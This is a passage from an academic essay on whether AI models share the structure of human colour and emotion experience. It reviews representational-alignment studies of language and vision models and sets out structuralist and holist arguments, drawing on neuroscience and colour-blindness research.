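
The rings are also hard to remove. When Karkada and colleagues deleted the counts of how often months occur together, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", vary with the seasons, and their co-occurrence with the months was enough to produce the ring.

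The theory was tested on months, years and places, with the colour wheel mentioned only as a likely further case. Older results from Abdou and colleagues give some support for extending it to colour. Plain counts of the words near each colour word, made without a language model, gave full-space correlations with CIELAB of 0.11 to 0.17. A linear map fitted to the same counts scored 0.70 to 0.72, not far below BERT. Much of what the fitted maps recover is therefore already present in simple text statistics.

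However, colour words are probably less regular than months. Abdou and colleagues found that colour words that appear in many fixed phrases aligned less well with CIELAB, citing phrases such as "Red Army", where "red" barely describes how something looks. Such phrases break the theory's assumption that how often two words occur together depends only on their distance on the cycle.

### Vision models

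Vision models learn from images, so it is less surprising that their structure partly resembles that of human vision. Most of the older studies used photographs of objects instead of colours or other simple qualities. People judge the similarity of objects by what they know about them as well as by how they look, so these studies are only indirect evidence about quality spaces. But they show in detail what happens when a researcher selects or reweights a model's dimensions.

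In *Extracting low-dimensional psychological representations from convolutional neural networks*, Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) used VGG-19, an image classifier whose last layer before the output produces 4,096 numbers, or features. For each of six sets of 120 photographs, ten people had rated how similar the images in each pair were. They trained a small network to combine the features into a few new directions that predicted these ratings. They compared its predictions with those from the unweighted features, an earlier method that gives each feature its own weight, and principal components. The table shows the share of variance in human ratings that each approach explained.

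| Images | Principal components | All features, unweighted | 64 learned directions | All features, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Vehicles | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Mixed | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Furniture | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Vegetables | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

Just six learned directions explained 60 per cent of the variance for animals, slightly more than all 4,096 unweighted features. Principal components usually did worse than the learned directions, even though the researchers fitted weights to them too. So the directions in which VGG-19's features vary most are not always the ones that matter most for human similarity. Jha and colleagues also found that directions learned from one kind of object were generally poor at predicting similarity for other kinds.

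Pruning is a stricter way of choosing dimensions, because it keeps some features at their original strength and removes the rest. In *Enhancing Interpretability using Human Similarity Judgements to Prune Word Embeddings*, Flechas Manrique, Bao and colleagues (2023) pruned vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector of 300 features. They ranked the features by how much the match with human ratings dropped when each one was removed. They then added the features back in that order and kept the set that gave the best match. To test the result, they held out every rating involving one word, chose the features using the remaining ratings, and repeated this for each word.

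Prediction improved in all eight categories they tried, and significantly in seven. The average correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for furniture and from 0.20 to 0.37 for birds. The pruned sets contained between 58 and 131 of the 300 features on average, and no feature appeared in the pruned sets for more than six of the eight categories. Flechas Manrique and colleagues also describe an earlier result in which Tarigopula and colleagues kept about a fifth or fewer of VGG-19's features and predicted new human judgments better than with all of them.

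In *Explaining Human Comparisons Using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2024) pruned the 512 feature maps in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19. Each map records how strongly a learned visual pattern is present at each place in the image. Pruning improved prediction in all 12 of their tests, which covered six categories and two versions of the network, and it also helped with a range of other architectures. It removed more than half of the maps in only five of the 12 tests. Truong and colleagues held out pairs of images instead of whole images, so their test was easier than the one for GloVe.

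These improvements show that some of a model's features reduce its agreement with human judgments, because removing features that affected every distance equally would not have raised the rank correlation.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, reduced the human and model structures separately to small sets of dimensions before comparing them. They used 4.7 million human choices of the odd one out among three images, covering 1,854 objects. For VGG-16, they computed the odd one out in 20 million triplets by finding the image with the least similar activations. They found 68 dimensions that could reproduce the human choices and 70 that could reproduce those computed from VGG-16. The 70 dimensions captured 84 per cent of the variance in the similarities between images.

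The human similarities correlated at 0.55 with those from VGG-16, which accounted for about 30 per cent of their variance. Forty of the 70 dimensions used to summarise a 4,096-unit layer of the model supplied 95 per cent of that agreement. The agreement is therefore spread over many properties rather than a few excellent matches.

Even well-matched dimensions differed in content. One VGG-16 dimension resembled a human dimension for animals, but cages and mesh scored high on it and some animals scored low. Raters judged most human dimensions to be about meaning, but judged more of VGG-16's to be about appearance or a mixture of the two. Mahner and colleagues also found this visual bias in four other networks.

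In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) gave images of 330 colour chips to eleven vision transformers, a newer type of image network. They compared the distances between the colours in each network's full representation space with a model of how strongly people associate each colour with 86 overlapping categories, based on a survey of 2,496 people. When they rendered the chips as shaded spheres, the rank correlations were between 0.44 and 0.67. Controlling for ordinary CIELAB distance lowered them to between −0.03 and 0.47, so much of the agreement reflects basic colour distance.

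The two best models were masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of images. They scored almost the same on flat patches as on spheres, whereas one version of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, rose from 0.40 to 0.56. So a full-space score can depend on how a researcher presents the same colours. It also depends on the human data. Igali and Shamoi describe a study by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi that compared sixteen networks with direct judgments of colour similarity and found that CLIP came closest to the fine detail of the human structure.

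### How much of a model matches, and in which layers

The part of a model that matches human quality structure can span only a few directions yet involve many more units. Two directions can hold a map of valence and arousal, and six predict much of how people compare animals, but each direction can be a mixture of thousands of units. Pruning gives a better estimate of how many features are involved, which in GloVe was between a fifth and two-fifths of them. The pruning studies also suggest that no single human-like part of a model serves every domain, because the useful features change from one category to another.

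In Gemma-2-9B, the two largest dimensions form a map of emotions that matches human ratings, but they hold no more than about a fifth of the variance. This limit follows from the participation ratio, which Choi and Weber found to be about 17. The ratio would be 1 if a single dimension held all the variance and 17 if 17 dimensions shared it equally. A map of the 20 emotions they used can have at most 19 dimensions, so the variance was spread almost evenly.

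That estimate partly reflects how Choi and Weber measured distance. The classifiers for Gemma averaged more than 90 per cent accuracy, so most pairs of emotions came out almost equally far apart and the variance was spread over many dimensions. In Llama 3.1-8B, Sun and colleagues found that the direction along which the emotion vectors varied most correlated with valence at 0.89. The human-like part can therefore be one of the largest sources of variation in a domain, as the circle is in Karkada and colleagues' theory.

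These figures all describe variation among a small set of emotions or words. None of the studies measured how much of a model's variance over ordinary text or images belongs to a human-like colour or emotion map. That share is probably far smaller, since ordinary inputs also differ in topic, grammar, objects and much else.

The layer that best matches human quality structure depends on both the domain and the input. For colour codes, Singh and Chopra found the best match in the early-middle layers. For colour descriptions, Loyola and colleagues found it in the first few layers, and in three of five models it came before any processing by the first layer. This is probably because the vector for "red" already reflects how people use the word, whereas a model has to work out the colour of "#9B081A" from its characters. Emotion structure persists into later layers than colour structure does.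 Singh and Chopra found it fairly stable there, and Choi and Weber found that all of the last 14 layers of Mistral-7B matched the human map.

Vision models show a similar contrast. Igali and Shamoi found that agreement with human colour categories was strong in the early layers and declined towards the output in every model except the masked autoencoders. Mahner and colleagues found that VGG-16's penultimate layer matched people most closely on similarities between objects. Colour is available directly from the pixels, but recognising an animal or a chair takes more processing.

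A full-space score can fall while the colour structure remains, because other differences can grow larger. However, in the language models that Loyola and colleagues studied, their linear classifiers also became less accurate in later layers, which suggests that some of the colour information was lost or became harder to extract. They also found that layers whose variance was spread over more directions tended to match CIELAB better. A layer can therefore have many active dimensions and still match well, as long as the differences they add do not overwhelm those between colours.

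## The view that a matching part is enough

Models that contain the colour ring also represent a great deal else. On one view this makes no difference, because a system shares the structure of colour as soon as the human colour map embeds in it. The argument has four steps:

1. A colour's similarities to and differences from the other colours make it the colour it is.
2. An embedding of the human colour space in a model preserves those similarities and differences.
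3. Whatever the embedding leaves out is not colour.
4. The model therefore has the human colour structure, and its surplus dimensions add to that structure without changing it.

The conclusion is again conditional: if the model did experience colours, they would resemble and differ from one another as they do for people.

According to structuralism, relations make a colour what it is. Fink and colleagues apply structuralism to one domain at a time, taking a domain to be a sensory modality or a part of one, such as colour within vision. In *A Theory of Sentience*, Clark (2000) describes orange in relational terms, as a reddish yellow that is equally similar to red and to yellow and is the complement of turquoise. This description mentions only other colours, so if it is complete, a system that also represents sounds or French grammar can still have everything that makes orange orange.

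An embedding preserves relations by definition, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that the machine's states outside the embedding are not colours. The earlier machine had a ring of four hues and two other states. If its noun state were replaced with a fifth colour that is next only to red, the four hues would still embed exactly as before, but red would have three neighbours among the colours instead of two. If red's relations to all the other colours make it what it is, this machine's red would not be the human red.

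Fink and colleagues accept the same consequence for people. Some people may have a fourth type of colour receptor and see extra shades, and on this account their colour experiences must differ from everyone else's. So even for a structuralist, an embedding is enough only if everything it leaves out is outside the domain.

### The argument from parity

The human brain also has far more structure than the colour space it supports. In V1 alone, Brouwer and Heeger measured about 4,500 voxels (small blocks of scanned tissue), pooled over five people, while the hues they showed lie on a ring that fits in two dimensions. If sharing the structure of colour required an isomorphism with everything a system represents, no human brain would meet the requirement. So the requirement must be weaker, and it would be unfair to hold machines to a stricter one than brains.

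The premise about brains comes from Fink and colleagues, who point out that a brain has plenty of structure that makes no difference to experience, such as the pattern of its neurons' masses. Their example of a successful match is also partial. The philosopher Paul Churchland mapped the solid of all perceivable colours onto a subspace of the activation space of a simple model of colour-processing cells, so even a model built for colour had activation states outside the mapped subspace.

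Clark explains why a brain must have at least as much structure as experience. If two colours produced the same inner state anywhere between the eye and the response, no later stage could distinguish them. Thomas Young similarly inferred in 1801 that the eye has at least three types of colour receptor, because people can match any coloured light by mixing three others. This reasoning sets a minimum for the brain's structure but no maximum, although Clark thinks it unparsimonious to assume more than the minimum.

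The parity argument shows that isomorphism with the whole is not necessary, but it doesn't show that an embedding is sufficient, which the view requires. Human brains might meet some further condition that a model fails, such as having the right computational context, which Paßler and Doerig consider essential to the content of an experience.

### Colour in the visual cortex

Activity in many brain areas correlates with colour experience, and Fink and colleagues use structure to decide which of these areas underlies it. Under their structural similarity constraint, the neural basis of a domain of experience must share that domain's structure. If red looks more like orange than like green, the activity pattern for red must in some respect be more similar to the pattern for orange than to the pattern for green.

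They illustrate the constraint with Brouwer and Heeger's experiment. The eight hues were equal in lightness, equally far from grey and evenly spaced round a ring in CIELAB. While the colours appeared, the participants watched a stream of letters for a white K followed by a black K, so they were not comparing hues. Brouwer and Heeger then projected each area's responses onto their first two principal components. In V4 the hues formed a nearly circular loop in the right order, and in VO1 only one hue was out of place. V1 showed no loop. Yet a classifier using the pooled V1 data named the colour correctly 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for V4 and 12.5 per cent for guessing.

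Fink and colleagues conclude that V1 processes colour at a stage before experience and that V4 is the best current candidate for the neural basis of colour experience. They present this as a comparison, not as proof, because V4 matches the colour ring imperfectly and another area might match it equally well. The evidence is also fairly thin. The contrast between V1 and V4 was weaker in individual participants than in the pooled data, though still significant across the five participants. Brouwer and Heeger later found the same advantage for V4 using a different colour space.

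The ring in V4 also matches only part of the area's activity, because it appears in two components and the comparison leaves out the others. A critic who rejects a ring in a language model because it needs a projection would have to reject this one too. Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, urges caution about both kinds of result, because researchers can choose how many dimensions to keep and the system may not use the ones they choose.

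The results from V1 show why a ring in any plane can't be enough. Brouwer and Heeger searched the other pairs of components and found some in V1 that placed similar hues side by side. The best pair accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variance, compared with about 11 per cent for the first two components. If this pair counted, V1 would pass the test and the constraint would no longer favour V4.

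Defenders of the view can reply that these rings did not represent colour well. In those planes, responses to the same colour on different runs did not cluster together, so a point's position was a poor guide to the colour the person had seen. An embedding has to send different colours to different places, and these planes barely separated them. Some of the rings may also have appeared by chance, since even 30 components give 435 pairs to search.

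Brouwer and Heeger also tested whether each visual area's arrangement of colours extended to a colour left out of the analysis. They modelled each voxel as a mixture of six channels tuned to different hues, fitted the mixtures to seven of the colours, and used them to identify the eighth. In V1, accuracy was 81 per cent for colours included in the fitting and 45 per cent for new ones. In V4, accuracy was not significantly lower for new colours. V1's response to orange was not halfway between its responses to red and yellow, so those two responses were little help in identifying orange. A defender could apply the same test to a language model, requiring its colour structure to predict where new colours fall.

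### From brains to language models

Kob defends a methodological holism, which uses relations to identify qualities without claiming that the relations are all there is to them. A seat number can pick out one passenger on a train without making the passenger who they are. Similarly, a position in colour space can pick out orange without settling what gives orange its character. Kob also treats structural similarity as a matter of degree, so an imperfect match still counts to some extent.

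The methodological version is easier to defend, but it supports a weaker conclusion about machines. If the colour map embeds in a model, the two share a set of relations, and that may be all someone means by sharing the structure of colour. But this doesn't show that the model's blue, if it had one, would be like a person's. That would also require the structuralist claim that relations determine what a colour is like, which Kob deliberately leaves out of the method.

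In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) mainly ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They also discuss the philosopher David Rosenthal's view that colour experiences have contents arranged in a similarity space, with red closer to orange than to yellow. They suggest that language models may satisfy this structural condition.

They rely partly on the work of Abdou and colleagues and partly on an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 a few examples that paired colour names with the red, green and blue values that screens use. Even when the examples were all reds, GPT-3 could predict the values for blues. This suggests that it had learned how the two families of colours are related, although the evidence comes from its answers and not from its activations.

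Goldstein and Levinstein are right to say only that models "may" satisfy the condition. In the models Abdou and colleagues studied, a fitted linear map could recover colour structure that had little effect on distances in the full space. By the standard that Fink and colleagues apply to the brain, those models look more like V1 than V4. Singh and Chopra's later results for colour codes support the suggestion better. Goldstein and Levinstein add that structure alone may not determine what a state represents, because different sets of physical properties can stand in the same relations.

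None of these works contains the whole argument, and none claims that an embedding is sufficient for a machine to share the structure of colour. Kob, like Fink and colleagues, writes about people who are certainly conscious and uses structure mainly to rule out brain areas. Fink (2024), in *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism*, prefers tests that avoid the question of non-human consciousness, and holds that a structural mapping can explain why an experience has a certain character but not why there is an experience at all. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss machines, but they are concerned with representation.

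### What belongs to colour

If everything the embedding leaves out has to lie outside colour, we need a way to tell which parts of the model's representation are about colour. Defining the colour part as the part that matches human colour structure would be circular, because that part would match by definition.

Philosophers meet a similar problem when they try to distinguish the senses. As Gray (2012) recounts, Paul Grice pointed out that it is difficult to identify types of sense organ without mentioning the objects or stimuli they respond to. Defining colour as what eyes detect is circular if eyes are defined as the organs that detect colour. A text-only language model doesn't even have separate sense organs, since words for colours, tastes and grammar all arrive in the same stream of tokens.

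In practice, researchers choose the inputs and study the states those inputs produce. Clark treats stimuli as only a starting point. They help to pick out a colour but can't define it, because physically different lights can look the same and the same light can look different when its surroundings change. Defenders of the view may need only a starting point, because the choice of inputs determines which states a researcher compares but not how those states are arranged. For example, V1 and V4 responded to the same eight colours, but only V4's main components formed the ring. If a researcher chooses a plane because the ring appears in it, however, the result needs to be checked on colours that weren't used to make the choice.

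The inputs affect how large the domain appears to be. Clark notes that three dimensions, hue, saturation and brightness, are enough for coloured lights under laboratory conditions. But brown is missing from that space, because it appears only when the surroundings are brighter. Gloss, translucency, shadow and mist need further dimensions. A ring of hues at one lightness is therefore only part of colour space, and a model could match that part while arranging the other colours differently.

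Defenders could restrict their claim to the matching part and say that the model shares the structure of hue, but smaller domains are easier to match. Red and green alone embed in anything with two different states, if the only relation between them is that they differ. Fink and colleagues concede a similar point about hunger and satiety, whose structure may be so simple that a researcher could find it anywhere in the brain.

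Clark's account of matching suggests a less arbitrary boundary. One shade can match a second, and the second a third, even though the first and third look different. Colours could then count as one domain because chains of such matches lead from red through orange to yellow and on to every other colour, but never to a sour taste. This boundary comes from people's judgments before anyone looks at a model, so it avoids the circularity. It also prevents a defender from picking out a few convenient colours. This makes the test harder, because the domain then includes at least the whole colour solid and perhaps gloss and transparency too.

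Such boundaries may not follow the five senses. In *Representationalism and Molyneux's question*, Weger uses quality space theory to support an account that spans the senses. Molyneux asked whether someone born blind who gained sight could recognise by eye the shapes they knew by touch. If seen and felt shapes belong to one space, comparing shape in vision alone would leave out part of the domain. Colour is a better case for the view, since people can't feel or hear it.

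Others doubt that there is a principled boundary. Gray reports that Matthew Nudds argued for explaining why people divide the senses as they do, rather than looking for criteria that match the everyday division. Defenders can accept this if they state which items and relations they are comparing. The claim that a model shares the structure of 93 named colours under one similarity measure is true or false even if the word "colour" is vague. But it is narrower than the claim that the model shares human colour structure.

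### Comparing experience with experience

The parity argument compares human colour experience with the brain that supports it, whereas the question about machines is whether two systems would have the same experiential structure. Neurons' masses can be ignored because they correspond to nothing in experience. A person's sense of pitch also lies outside the colour ring, but the person does experience it. Nobody knows whether a model's surplus dimensions would be more like neurons' masses or more like pitch if the model had experiences. The comparison with the brain therefore shows that extra structure in the physical system can be harmless, but does not establish whether extra structure in experience would be.

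Defenders can answer with a comparison between people. A hearing person experiences pitch and someone born deaf does not, but few would conclude that the two see different colours. The hearing person has something extra in experience itself, and the structure of colour still seems to be shared. Holists who think that every domain affects every other would dispute the example, but it fits how researchers work. Kawakita and colleagues compared people's experiences of colour without first checking whether those people agreed about tastes.

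Some experiments also link one part of the brain to one feature of experience. Fink describes a study that predicted how strongly a person would experience illusions of size from the surface area of their V1. One such illusion is the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which surrounding circles change how large a central circle looks. The prediction did not require mapping the rest of the person's experience. V1 can therefore be a good candidate for the experience of size but a poor one for colour, as one would expect if structures match domain by domain. But these studies did not vary the rest of experience, so they don't show that it is irrelevant.

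The comparison between deaf and hearing people is weaker when applied to machines, because they share almost everything apart from hearing, including vision, touch, taste, emotion and a human body. A language model might share a colour ring and a map of emotions with humans and differ in nearly everything else. If what lies outside the shared domain is irrelevant, the amount of it should be irrelevant too, but the human example supports this only where that amount is small.

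Colours also occur as parts of larger experiences, such as the sight of a red cup on a wooden table. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* proposes connecting the parts to the whole with sheaves, which are mathematical tools for attaching data to overlapping parts and checking whether the data fit together. The framework links each part of an experience to measurements of its qualities and gives conditions for the parts to form a unified whole. Its worked example is the experience of visual space. In these terms, a person and a machine could have the same colour structure but differ in how colours combine with shapes and places. Defenders of the view can accept this, since they claim a match only for colour.

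## The view that the whole structure has to match

Holists and people who think a matching part is enough agree that relations make an experience what it is, but holists conclude that the whole structure has to match. Red is more like orange than like blue, but it also seems warmer than blue and differs from a sour taste and from the sound of a flute. If red's likeness to orange helps to make it red, it would be odd for its other relations to make no difference merely because they involve things other than colours. Holists therefore count relations to everything else the system represents. On this view, a model could contain a perfect copy of the human colour ring without sharing any human colours, because its colours would be related differently to the things it represents outside the ring.

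Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, compares all of a person's possible experiences to an elastic web. Adding or removing a single experience or link can shift much or even all of the web. On this view, an experience is defined entirely by its place in the web, so any experience that shifts becomes a different one. Lyre models this on holism about meaning, the view that a word's meaning depends on its role in the whole language.

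Lyre gives hearing as one example. Older people can no longer hear the highest pitches, so the pitches that now sound very high to them used to sound only high. They rarely notice, because the whole web of experiences has changed and not just one experience. The example is suggestive, but an older person might hear a pitch exactly as before and describe it differently, and nobody can compare the old and new experiences directly to check.

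Keith Allen (2026) argues in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that a single difference changes relations throughout a structure, so if I see red differently from you, I also see every other colour differently. Kawakita and colleagues used 93 colours, which form 4,278 pairs. If only red looked different, the relations in 92 of those pairs, about 2 per cent, would change. But each of the other 92 colours would then have a different relation to red, so a strict holist would have to say that all 93 had changed.

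Allen adds that my colour experiences could all differ from yours even if their structures were the same, as in the old puzzle where tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to another. Lyre holds that the same structure means the same experiences, and so rejects this possibility. Allen therefore supports the claim that differences spread, but not the claim that structure is all there is to experience.

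### What an embedding leaves out

Two small machines show where the views differ. Both contain the ring used earlier, with red at (1, 0), yellow at (0, 1), green at (−1, 0) and blue at (0, −1). Each also has one more state, for heat, which is at (2, 0) in the "warm-red" machine and at (0, −2) in the "warm-blue" machine.

| Distance from heat to | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
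| Warm-red machine | 1 | 2.24 | 3 | 2.24 |
| Warm-blue machine | 2.24 | 3 | 2.24 | 1 |

An isometric embedding of the human ring only has to preserve the distances between hues, so red's distance from heat doesn't matter. Both machines therefore pass, and someone who thinks a matching part is enough would say that they have the same red. A holist would disagree, because only one machine's red is close to heat.

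Comparing the whole structures changes which colours correspond. A quarter turn maps the warm-red machine exactly onto the warm-blue one, heat included, but it maps red to blue. The ring alone maps onto itself in eight ways. In the warm-red machine, only two of these also preserve heat, one that leaves every colour in place and one that swaps yellow with blue.

This is the best argument for holism, because here a relation to something outside colour settles a question that the ring leaves open. Lyre uses a similar argument against the possibility of inverted colours. Dark objects absorb heat better than light ones, so swapping dark and light colours would disrupt the links between sight and touch. But the argument is weaker for real colour space, which is asymmetric. Lyre notes that people can distinguish more shades of red and green than of yellow and blue, and that red can be more saturated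 than yellow. Asymmetries like these may be enough to identify the hues without using relations to the other senses.

### The argument from category theory

Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021), in *A relational approach to consciousness*, look for a mathematical basis for defining experiences by their relations. They use category theory, which describes objects only through the arrows between them. In a category, every object has an arrow to itself, and any arrow from A to B combines with any arrow from B to C to give an arrow from A to C. In one of their examples, the objects are the experiences of a red sunset, a red crayon and red wine, and an arrow means "nearly indistinguishable in colour".

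Two objects are isomorphic if arrows run both ways between them and following one arrow and then the other is the same as staying put. Write $h^A$ for all the arrows from A to every object in the category. A theorem that follows from a result called the Yoneda lemma states that

$$h^A\cong h^B\iff A\cong B.$$

A and B are isomorphic exactly when A's relations to every object can be converted systematically into B's and back again. This criterion doesn't require comparing A and B directly or describing what either is like in itself. Tsuchiya and Saigo hope to use it where direct comparison is difficult, for instance to find out whether red looks the same at the edge of vision as at the centre.

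Tsuchiya and Saigo illustrate the theorem with the checker-shadow illusion, in which two squares of the same grey look different because one seems to lie in a shadow. According to the theorem, the squares should look alike once their relations to everything else agree. When the surrounding squares were painted white, Saigo saw the two as the same, while Tsuchiya found them more alike but still different. They don't claim to have a new explanation of the illusion, and they admit that the theorem yields no surprises when there is at most one arrow between any two objects, as in all their simple examples.

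Near-indistinguishability is also a doubtful choice of arrow, because arrows in a category must compose. A chain of nearly identical shades can lead from red to yellow, so red and yellow would count as nearly indistinguishable. Tsuchiya and Saigo suggest replacing these arrows with degrees of similarity, using "enriched" categories, for which a version of the lemma also holds.

Even with better arrows, the theorem does not support holism over the view that a part is enough. It holds in every category, however small, so it doesn't settle how much to include. In a category of colours, relations to colours are enough to fix a colour. If two colours are isomorphic, they also stay isomorphic when tones and tastes are added, as long as the old arrows remain. For example, if the crayon and the wine are isomorphic, composition turns any arrow from the crayon to a new object into an arrow from the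 wine to that object.

The theorem also compares two objects in the same category, and it assumes that we already know which object is which. On the ring of four hues, red is 0 steps from red, 1 from yellow, 2 from green and 1 from blue. Green's distances from the same hues are 2, 1, 0 and 1. The two lists differ, so red and green count as different. Without the names, the ring's symmetry makes the four hues interchangeable. To find a machine's red, we need a functor, which maps one category into another and preserves the arrows. We then have to decide again whether to map a part or the whole.

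For such comparisons, Tsuchiya and Saigo recommend a standard called categorical equivalence. For example, colours at the centre of vision can't match colours across the entire visual field one to one, because the entire field has extra copies, such as one apple on the left and another on the right. The two categories are still equivalent if every copy is indistinguishable in colour from something at the centre. Applied to a language model, this standard would allow several activation vectors for the same red but not states that have no human counterpart, so most surplus structure would still prevent equivalence.

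### Colour spaces with more or fewer dimensions

Differences in colour vision provide a more concrete test, because they add or remove dimensions within colour itself. Thompson (1992), in *Novel Colours*, begins with Frank Jackson's imaginary Fred, who sees every colour that other people see but also sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that differ, to him, in colour. Thompson argues that Fred's extra hue must belong to a new colour space, connected to at least one of our hues by a chain of resemblances. It can't fit into our colour space, because that space is closed and has no gap for a new hue, and it can't lie outside every colour space, because then nothing would make it a hue.

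Thompson reasons that if every relation among the colours is essential to them, the new space has to contain all of ours. But some relations seem inessential. Two observers may see different numbers of just-noticeable steps between the same two colours. Blue's identity doesn't seem to depend on its resemblance to green, since a person with red-green colour blindness presumably sees blue but no green. Thompson tentatively adopts the philosopher C. L. Hardin's proposal that the essential relations come from a colour's components. Orange, for example, has to be both reddish and yellowish.

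Thompson concludes that Fred's colour space has four dimensions and contains ours. It may also have a second new hue, opposite to the first, and mixtures of three hues where we see mixtures of at most two. If our colours are the slice in which the fourth coordinate is zero, all the distances among them are unchanged. On the view that matching part of the structure is enough, Fred's yellow is then the same as ours. A holist can reply that Fred's yellow differs from ours because it also has relations to the new hues. Preserving every relation among our colours doesn't settle the dispute, because none of those relations involves a new hue.

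Our space might instead be a collapsed version of Fred's, in which his two tomato colours merge into our single red. It would then be unclear which of the two, if either, was our red.

The same two readings apply to real people. Dichromats can match any light with a mixture of two others, whereas most people, called trichromats, need three. In *How Do Things Look to the Color-Blind?*, Byrne and Hilbert (2010) explain that some dichromats lack the pigment most sensitive to long wavelengths. They can't distinguish lights that differ only in their effect on that pigment, so all the colours along certain lines in colour space look alike to them. For example, bluish-green light of about 495 nanometres looks the same to them as white. In this sense, a dichromat's space is a collapsed version of a trichromat's. Collapsing the four-hue ring in the same way would put red and green at a single point,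 halfway between yellow and blue.

We can't tell from the collapse what the remaining colours look like. Byrne and Hilbert point out that, as far as matching experiments can show, a green light might look to a dichromat the way orange light looks to other people. It might also look grey, or have a hue that other people never see. To say that a dichromat's space is part of ours, we also have to decide where in our space it belongs.

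On the usual view, red-green dichromats see only yellow, blue, white, grey and black, which form a flat slice through our colour space. *Colour blindness* describes an older alternative, held by the nineteenth-century scientists Helmholtz and Maxwell, that "red-blind" people had sensations of green and violet but called them yellow and blue. Either pair would give a space with two opposite hues, so we can't use similarity judgments alone to decide between these views. We also can't use them to rule out the "alien" view, on which dichromats see hues that have no place in our space.

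Asking people is not straightforward either. Byrne and Hilbert describe a study by Shepard and Cooper in which dichromats' judgments of coloured cards formed roughly a line, while their judgments of colour names formed a circle much like other people's. Dichromats have learned how the words relate, even for colours they can't tell apart by sight.

The most direct evidence comes from the rare people who are dichromatic in only one eye. In red-green cases, the only stimuli that look the same through both eyes are those that look pure yellow or pure blue through the non-dichromatic eye. This supports the view that dichromats see part of our colour space, and counts against Lyre's prediction that people with red-green colour blindness experience every colour differently. The evidence is limited because few such people have been studied, and in a significant share of them the supposedly normal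 eye was itself unusual. A holist can also reply that these people see red and green with that eye, so their yellow belongs to a fuller structure than an ordinary dichromat's does.

Byrne and Hilbert also examine whether essential resemblances show that dichromats must see different hues from ours. Even if yellow is essentially more like orange than like green, it doesn't follow that someone who sees yellow must also see orange and green, because yellow could resemble orange even if that person never sees orange. Holists need the stronger claim that a quality depends on its relations to other experiences the person can have. Lyre makes this claim, but the resemblances between colours don't establish it.

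A dichromat's colour space might overlap with ours without being exactly a part of it. Allen, Quinlan and colleagues (2021), in *What is it like to be colour-blind?*, describe Byrne and Hilbert's own view as intermediate. On that view, dichromats share our white, grey, black, pure yellow and pure blue, but where we see orange, they see a bare yellowishness that we never see without a more specific hue. Allen and colleagues also discuss the view that dichromats can see reds and greens under good conditions. In one earlier study, dichromats performed more like trichromats when the coloured area filled more than 8 degrees of their visual field. If that reflects what they experience, the number of dimensions in a dichromat's colour space may depend on the viewing conditions as well as the person.

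Tsuchiya and Saigo go further, suggesting that colour experience can't arise without the entire set of relations among colours. They point out that no clinical report describes a patient who lost red but kept the other colours. When brain damage causes colour blindness, it removes all colour from part of the visual field. However, Byrne and Hilbert note that injury or disease occasionally turns a trichromat into a dichromat, usually because the short-wavelength receptors lose function. If such people keep some of their hues, colour experience can survive without the full set of relations.

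Some people with a fourth type of receptor may be like Fred. Newall (2025), in *What is it like to be a tetrachromat?*, draws on scientific and anecdotal evidence to argue that they see new elementary colours, which other people can't see or even imagine. These colours would add a dimension but need not change any distance among the familiar hues. Matching experiments could reveal the extra dimension, but not whether a tetrachromat's yellow looks like ours.

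### If no two people share a colour

In 1992 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holism about meaning would prevent people from sharing meanings. If each meaning depends on the whole network, two people whose networks differ at all mean different things by every word. The same argument applies to experience. People's colour judgments vary, so strict holism implies that no two people share any colour experience. A language model would also fail to share ours, but this would not distinguish it from other people.

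Lyre accepts this consequence and argues that we should expect experiences to vary considerably from person to person. Kob adds that large differences in colour experience could go unnoticed because everyday colour words are too coarse to reveal them. This is a reasonable reply, since people can communicate without sharing sensations, even if they need to share meanings. But people with typical colour vision presumably have colour experiences that are more like one another's than like those of dichromats, and an all-or-nothing standard doesn't allow for degrees of similarity.

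Holists can require similarity instead of sameness, so that two people share a colour to some degree. Kob cites evidence that people's brain activity has a common structure with individual variations, and that each person's variations help to explain their behaviour. But such studies compare responses to a chosen set of stimuli, so they compare only a selected part of the whole structure.

A holist might hope to avoid that choice by counting everything. One way to define how far two systems share a quality $a$ is

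$$s(a)=\frac{\sum_b w(a,b)\,m(a,b)}{\sum_b w(a,b)}.$$

Here $m(a,b)$ is 1 if the relation between $a$ and another item $b$ matches across the systems, and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w(a,b)$ is how much that relation counts.

Suppose a person represents 93 colours and 907 other things, and a machine's representation matches all the relations among the colours but no others. Each colour has 999 relations, of which 92 match. If all relations have equal weight, the machine shares each colour to a degree of only 0.09. If relations to things other than colours have no weight, the degree is 1. Equal weighting is no more neutral than ignoring those relations, because the score then depends on how finely the researcher divides up the rest of the world. Adding another 1,000 sounds and smells would halve the score without changing any relation among the colours.

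A more sensible rule would give more weight to the relations that affect a quality most. Red's relation to orange would then count heavily, and its relation to the sound of a flute hardly at all. Measuring degrees of sharing therefore requires deciding how much each relation matters, but not drawing a sharp boundary around colour. If the weights outside colour are close to zero, graded holism gives nearly the same answer as comparing colour alone.

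### Relations to the other senses and to emotion

The dispute is then about how much weight relations outside colour deserve. Lyre is a holist in principle, since on this view no sense works in strict isolation, but thinks the influences between senses are typically weak. Researchers can therefore treat each sense as independent for most practical purposes, except in people with synaesthesia, whose senses are unusually connected. How strong the influences are is an empirical question.

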